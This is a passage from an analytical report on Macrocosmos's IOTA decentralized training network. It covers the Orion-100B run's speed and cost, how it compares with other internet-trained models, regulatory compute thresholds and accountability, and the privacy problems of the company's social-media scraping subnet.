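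The gain in speed is much clearer. On eight GPUs connected at 80 Mbps, the uncompressed model processed 609 tokens per second, while the compressed model with Muon processed 6,795. The uncompressed model reached 7,530 tokens per second over a data-center link 125 times as fast. Above about 800 Mbps, compression barely changed the speed of a model this size, because calculation took longer than communication.

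### A failed launch and a smaller model

Macrocosmos launched IOTA well before ResBM was ready. Cruz recalls in *Orion-100B* that IOTA started in early June 2025, open to anyone, with a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages. The system "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and attacks. In July the company reduced the model to 1.5 billion parameters in three stages.

Macrocosmos ran more than 700 experiments on the smaller model between August 2025 and April 2026, rebuilding the software as it went. Training became about ten times faster. The experiments used almost 15 trillion tokens in total, but Cruz says they were meant to make the system reliable, not to train a useful model.

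In late 2025 the company also released Train at Home, an app that lets MacBook owners contribute to training. TAO Daily's *Training at Home Launch* says that users join with one click and earn subnet 9's alpha tokens. Macrocosmos admitted them gradually from a waiting list and hoped to grow from hundreds of machines to tens of thousands. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* documentation now describes the app as permissionless. Cruz says the app uses the same technology as Orion-100B but needs more work before it can train a model of that size with acceptable speed and results.

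Steeves, known on Bittensor as Const, started another open run on IOTA in June 2026. The run used 128 machines to train a 3-billion-parameter model, with a target of 50 billion tokens. TAO Daily wrote admiringly that he had set it up in five minutes for about 5 TAO, but reported no results. It also said the machines belonged to 128 strangers, but this is hard to verify because the network does not check identities.

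### What Orion-100B achieved

For Orion-100B, also in June 2026, Macrocosmos divided a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages. It used three complete copies of the model, or replicas, with one GPU per stage in each, for a total of 48 GPUs. They were identical A100s in five US data centers, with median speeds of 856 Mbps for uploads and 1,322 Mbps for downloads. The company used ResBM at 64× compression, which shrank each transfer of activations from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. At the median upload speed, this cuts the time per transfer from about 1.3 seconds to 0.02.

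The GPUs averaged 30.8% model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of their peak arithmetic speed that went into useful training work. Cruz equates this with about 65% of the speed of similar GPUs housed together. But both figures leave out synchronization, which took 22 minutes after every 100 minutes of training. If synchronization in a data center takes almost no time, the overall speed was closer to 53%. Cruz expects that synchronizing a tenth as often would nearly eliminate the delay without harming the model, but Orion-100B did not test this.

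Macrocosmos stopped the run for cost reasons after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At Cruz's lowest quoted price of $1.25 per GPU per hour, the run would have cost about $2,900. The loss fell steadily and the replicas stayed consistent, so the system can at least begin training a model of this size. The run was too short to show whether the model would eventually learn as well as an uncompressed one.

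By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model needs around 2 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Orion-100B processed less than a thousandth of that. Reaching 2 trillion would have taken roughly seven years at the 9,000 tokens per second that Cruz reports for the training phases, or ten years at the run's average pace over the two days. More GPUs would shorten the training, but it's unclear how well IOTA would work with the hundreds of replicas that a large open network might supply.

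Macrocosmos also postponed most of the conditions that make training over the internet difficult. It planned to add mixed hardware first, then machines that their owners can reclaim at short notice, then untrusted participants, and finally consumer devices. As of early December 2026, the company does not seem to have reported another Orion run, and its IOTA product page lists none.

### Did it make training cheaper?

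Cruz argues that Orion-100B makes an economic case for distributed training, comparing the hourly price of one replica: $20 for Orion's 16 A100s and about $50 for the eight B200s that Covenant AI required. This is a reasonable measure of the cost of taking part, especially as an individual could join an Orion-style run with a single GPU at $1.25 an hour. It is a poor measure of the cost of training a model, because the two replicas provide very different amounts of computing.

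Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second and the B200 at about 2,250 trillion, in the 16-bit format common in training. The Covenant replica costs 2.5 times as much as Orion's but has 3.6 times the peak speed, so Orion's hardware was about 44% more expensive per unit of peak computing.

Orion used its chips more efficiently, which narrows the gap. The settings Lidin and colleagues published imply that each replica, at $50 an hour, processed about 9,300 tokens per second on a 72-billion-parameter model, including synchronization. Orion's three replicas together cost $60 an hour and processed about 7,400 tokens per second on a 100-billion-parameter model. The work of training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Orion did about 8% less work per dollar. The shortfall is 21% based on the number of tokens Orion actually processed in two days. On these figures,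 Macrocosmos made it cheaper to join a training run but did not reduce the overall cost of training.

TAO Daily went further and reported that Orion-100B had trained at 30% of the cost of a centralized run. Cruz's report contains no such figure. At 65% of data-center speed, training would cost 30% as much as in a data center only if data-center A100s rented for about $6.40 an hour. That is slightly more than the price Cruz gives for a B200, which is seven times as fast.

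### How other projects compare

Orion-100B had more parameters than the other main models trained over the internet, but they were trained for far longer. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, Nous Research's Consilience 40B and Covenant AI's Covenant-72B all used data parallelism. The closest comparison is Pluralis-8B, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained with pipeline parallelism (*Agora*, 2026). The table uses the standard estimate of compute, 6 × parameters × tokens.

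| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Open to strangers? | Usable model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | No | No; stopped after two days |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | No; approved participants only | Yes, but weak |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | No; approved participants only | Public, but very weak |
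| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes, with at least eight B200s | Yes, including a chatbot |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Yes, after automated checks | Training finished; loss close to a data-center run's |

Covenant-72B was trained with about 700 times as much compute as Orion-100B and is the strongest internet-trained model with published scores. Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, and it scored 67.1%, compared with 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2% for Consilience. Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B therefore matched an old model of similar size, using about half as many training tokens. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presented Consilience mainly as proof that the method worked and announced a move to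 models meant to be useful.

Pluralis has gone further than Macrocosmos in testing pipeline parallelism on strangers' machines. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports that in September 2025 it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens with 303 active participants, many with connections slower than 100 Mbps. Pluralis-8B followed in 2026, with 330 contributor nodes that were mostly consumer GPUs. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, and the system achieved 63% of the efficiency of a data-center baseline. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* also lists a 13-billion-parameter systems test from September 2026, which processed 62.4 billion tokens. These models are much smaller than Orion-100B, but the runs included the unreliable, mixed hardware that Macrocosmos left for later.

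Attracting enough of that hardware may be harder than connecting it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that such training is technically feasible even at the scale of the leading models, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather that much computing power this decade. A snapshot of Pluralis's dashboard from the Pluralis-8B run shows the company supplying 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%, though the shares may have changed over the 40 days.

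## What do its networks mean for AI governance, and who is accountable?

Macrocosmos presents decentralized training as a way to keep AI from belonging to a few large companies. Others worry that governments could not inspect or halt dangerous training if nobody were in charge of it. IOTA is still far too small to fall under the laws aimed at powerful models, and it relies on a central program that Macrocosmos appears to run. The company's data business raises more immediate questions because it already sells posts linked to identifiable people.

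### The case for open training, and the case against

In its mission statement, Macrocosmos calls AI "too important to be locked behind closed doors". It argues that a few organizations hold most large-scale computing power, which limits innovation and slows progress.

The argument is stronger when it concerns power. If only one company can train a leading model, that company decides what the model will refuse to do, who may use it and at what price. It can also withdraw the model, by choice or under government pressure. If thousands of people could pool their hardware to train a comparable model and keep copies, nobody could take it away from them. For this reason, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called distributed training one of the most significant "political technologies" in AI research in *Import AI 418*. He suspects that centralized training will always be better, because machines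 in one place lose less time to communication. But even a somewhat weaker open model would give the leading companies' customers an alternative.

The opposing argument also rests on the fact that nobody could take the model away. If tests halfway through a run showed that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a laboratory could stop training, and a government could order it to. On a network with no one in charge, every miner earns money by continuing, and if one quits on principle, the others earn more. Once copies of the weights are public, nobody can recall them. On this view, some concentration of control is worth accepting because someone can then be forced to stop training.

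The disagreement is largely about whether abuse by a few people in control is more dangerous than misuse by many people whom nobody controls. Both sides assume a network that nobody controls, but IOTA has a controller. Macrocosmos chose Orion-100B's architecture and training data and decided when to stop training. Cruz expects that admitting untrusted participants will remove "the final centralized pillar of the system", but those participants would still take instructions from the orchestrator, and contributing a GPU would not in itself give them a say in what the model learns.

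### Why laws count operations

A developer can estimate how much computation a model's training will take before there is a model to test. The largest runs need so many chips that only a few companies can afford them, and their data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI points out that governments can regulate such training relatively easily as long as it makes economic sense only for a handful of the biggest companies. Laws therefore use compute thresholds to single out the most powerful models without burdening everyone else.

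The table compares the main thresholds with Orion-100B and Covenant-72B.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main consequence | Orion-100B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidance on the AI Act | 10²³ | A language model usually counts as "general-purpose", with duties on documentation, copyright and training data | 150 times below | 5 times above |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed "systemic risk", with duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | 15,000 times below | 21 times below |
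| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish safety information and report critical incidents | 150,000 times below | 210 times below |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and exempt open-source models from some documentation duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which would exclude any Bittensor subnet owner. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

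Orion-100B trained at 9,000 tokens per second, or about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 59 years, or 72 with the pauses for synchronization. Finishing in one year would take about 2,800 A100s, or nearly 3,500 with the pauses, if efficiency held at that scale. At Orion's price of $1.25 per GPU per hour, running nearly 3,500 A100s for a year would cost about $38 million, more than the value of all the IOTA tokens in circulation in July 2025.

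Epoch AI doubts that internet training will catch up with the leading laboratories this decade, but a run can cross the EU threshold without matching theirs. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A training network of that size could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining infrastructure is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these two cases, Epoch AI infers that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

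These comparisons cover what people have assembled for other purposes, so they don't predict what people will assemble for AI. Still, the largest decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. At that rate, a decentralized run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B. However, the trend started from almost nothing, and Covenant AI has since left Bittensor.

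The number of training operations can also overstate what an internet-trained model can do. Epoch AI cites experiments with DiLoCo, a form of data parallelism, in which going from one participant to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a data center to get the same result. A run of 10²⁵ operations with that many participants might therefore produce a model no better than one trained in a data center with fewer than 2 × 10²⁴.

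Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a highly capable model could fall below California's threshold. A fixed threshold therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as algorithms improve, even if decentralized training never grows. Epoch AI expects better algorithms and more efficient hardware to keep decentralized runs from trailing far behind the leading models.

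### Finding, tracing and stopping a run

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that community-run training could make AI development harder to detect and shut down. It adds that other tools, such as export controls on chips, would remain useful. A regulator would also have to work out who was responsible, which can be difficult even when the run is public.

**Detection.** The GPUs needed to reach 10²⁵ in a year would provide less than one ten-thousandth of the AI computing power Epoch AI counted worldwide. Spread across many providers, they would look like ordinary small rentals. But a network that recruits strangers has to advertise, and Bittensor records its payments on a public blockchain. Macrocosmos also lets anyone look up why it chose each GPU for an IOTA run, including the price, location and provider. But it keeps these records only when auditing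 is switched on, so they would not expose an operator who wanted to hide.

**Attribution.** Bittensor identifies miners by wallet address. The Train at Home app requires no account, though Macrocosmos may store a machine's location and hardware details. The company itself is easy to find. It is registered in the United Kingdom as Macrocosmos Ltd., has a London office and contracts with customers under English law.

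Macrocosmos can almost certainly stop an IOTA training run, so a court or regulator would know whom to order to stop it. IOTA's operators can use the orchestrator to remove a miner at any time. They can also ban a person, which removes all of that person's machines at once, and raise or lower an individual miner's pay. Macrocosmos does not name the people who hold these powers, but it runs IOTA's public services on its own web domain and ended Orion-100B itself. Someone else could build a similar orchestrator in another country, but would have to attract miners to it.

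The weights a run has already produced remain after it is stopped. Each IOTA miner needs only part of the model, but a group with at least one machine at every stage could assemble the whole. For the 1.5-billion-parameter test model, which had three stages, three machines would be enough. Macrocosmos does not appear to have said who keeps the complete weights after a merge, or who may decide to release them.

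Macrocosmos does not appear to have published safety tests of its own models or a policy on when it would withhold one. The closest thing is a contest it runs with Aurelius on subnet 1. Miners look for a way to alter the internal activations of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, so that its answers express a chosen concept, such as positive sentiment, and remain coherent. This is research on controlling a model, and it does not test the risks of models trained on IOTA. The lack of a policy has probably done little harm so far, because IOTA has not produced a capable model. But the company says it aims to train models at the scale of the leading laboratories, where EU law would require safety evaluations.

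### Who counts as the developer?

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even for free. The European Commission says in its guidance that when several parties build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator. SB 53 applies to whoever trained a model above the law's threshold or initiated the training.

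Macrocosmos fits both definitions for a model that it plans and releases itself. It sets the task, pays for the work through the subnet and coordinates it through the orchestrator. Its role was less clear under the old contest, when miners chose their own data and published their own models, so the miner looked more like the developer and Macrocosmos like the organizer of a prize. The move to IOTA made it easier to hold one company responsible, even though it spread the computing across more machines.

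IOTA miners are closer to hardware suppliers. They process the batches they receive, and a miner who tried to train differently would fail the validators' checks. Validators inspect the work but do not decide what the model is for. Token holders finance the subnet and can influence its rewards, but they have no evident control over a particular run. A miner, validator or token holder could take on more responsibility by releasing a model under their own name.

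The answer could also change from run to run. Steeves, for example, was more plausibly the initiator of his June 2026 run than Macrocosmos was. If the company leases the network to customers, as Squires has suggested, a customer who has a model trained and then releases it would probably be the provider.

In Macrocosmos' *Master Service Agreement*, customers acknowledge that the company does not control third-party participants and is not liable for what they do. This term may protect Macrocosmos from customers' claims, but a private contract cannot remove duties that the law places on developers.

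### What subnet 13 collects

Subnet 13, or Data Universe, pays miners to scrape social media, mainly X and Reddit. Customers place orders through Gravity by choosing hashtags, subreddits or keywords. Macrocosmos' *High volume, low cost* explains that the company splits each order among miners, who also scrape YouTube, and returns the posts in a structured file. An order can run for seven days. A faster service returns up to 1,000 posts per request and lets customers search X by username.

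In September 2025, the subnet's dashboard showed 55.8 billion records, with 46.2 million more arriving each day, though Macrocosmos warned that the figures might be wrong.

Validators score the data by source, topic, age and quantity. Reddit has a weight of 0.65 and X has 0.35. A topic that a miner picks independently gets a factor of 0.075, while one that validators have requested can get a much higher factor. Validators with more stake have more influence over which topics are requested. Posts over 30 days old score zero. Miners earn extra for uploading data to shared storage and for answering customers' immediate requests.

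To catch fakes, validators scrape some of the same posts themselves and compare the results. A miner's record in these checks becomes a credibility score between 0 and 1, and the final score is:

final score = (data score + bonuses) × credibility^2.5

A miner with a credibility of 0.8 keeps about 57% of the score, and one with 0.5 keeps only 18%. This gives miners a strong reason to deliver genuine posts, but the formula has no term for privacy or consent.

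Macrocosmos markets the data for brand monitoring, market research and training language models. OAK Research attributed the demand partly to the price of X's official API, which cost up to $54,000 a year for a million posts a month. Macrocosmos likewise promotes Gravity as an alternative to limited APIs and expensive data providers.

### Platform terms and privacy law

Macrocosmos states that anyone using Gravity must follow X's developer agreement and Reddit's API terms, but the service it sells seems inconsistent with that requirement. The company recommends that miners use the platforms' official APIs, but it also tells them how to set up Apify, a commercial scraping service. X's terms of service forbid scraping without its written consent. In June 2025, X also banned developers from using its content to train foundation models, and Reddit's API terms require permission from the owners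 of posts to train AI on them. Macrocosmos was still advertising its data for training language models in November 2026.

The company's instructions to miners contain a similar conflict. In a compliance policy, Macrocosmos (2025) prohibited miners from collecting copyrighted material without permission or a license. But many of the posts it pays them to collect are copyrighted, usually by the people who wrote them.

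Under UK and EU data-protection law, a public post is still personal data if it can be linked to a living person, and a username can be enough to make that link. Gravity's API returns the username, display name, account number and follower count with each post from X. Yet in the same policy, Macrocosmos said that it "does not directly collect or process data" and sought to avoid encouraging the collection of personal data.

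Its privacy policy, published alongside the customer agreement, contradicts this. In it, the company acknowledges that it may collect publicly posted names, email addresses and job titles, and may share public data with its users. It promises not to sell "User Data", but this term covers information about its customers, not the people whose posts they buy.

Macrocosmos assigns most of the legal duties to others. It tells miners to find a lawful basis for collecting personal data, inform the people concerned, handle their requests and report breaches within 72 hours. Customers who use its scraping tools agree that they are "solely responsible" for having a lawful basis. But the law places the main duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, and several parties can be controllers together. Macrocosmos writes the rules that reward collection, takes the orders and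 delivers the files, so it would struggle to show that it makes none of those decisions.

Legitimate interests is a more plausible legal basis than consent for collecting billions of posts from people who have no contact with the company. It requires a genuine purpose, data that is necessary for that purpose, and a fair balance with the rights of the people concerned. A company measuring general opinion of its brand could make a reasonable case, especially if it removed the usernames. Compiling one private person's posts, which the username search makes easy, would be harder to justify. Macrocosmos's privacy policy lists both legal bases but does not specify which applies to scraped posts.

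The law generally requires an additional legal ground for processing posts that contain information about health or political opinions, and it gives special weight to children's interests. The September 2025 dashboard listed r/teenagers among its top twelve Reddit communities.

Anonymizing the data would reduce these risks, and the subnet once did this for its public copies. According to Ecosyste.ms' *data universe*, a copy of the project's description from May 2025, miners could upload anonymized data to Hugging Face. By September, Macrocosmos was moving from public to private storage, and the API described in its current documentation identifies who wrote a post on X.

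People in the UK and EU can object to Macrocosmos using their data or ask the company to delete it. Macrocosmos can erase the copies it controls, but others may remain in miners' databases and in files customers have downloaded. The 30-day limit gives miners less reason to keep old posts but does not require them to delete any. Macrocosmos warns that it may restrict miners who deliberately and consistently break its policy, but does not explain alongside this warning how it would detect an anonymous miner ignoring a deletion request.
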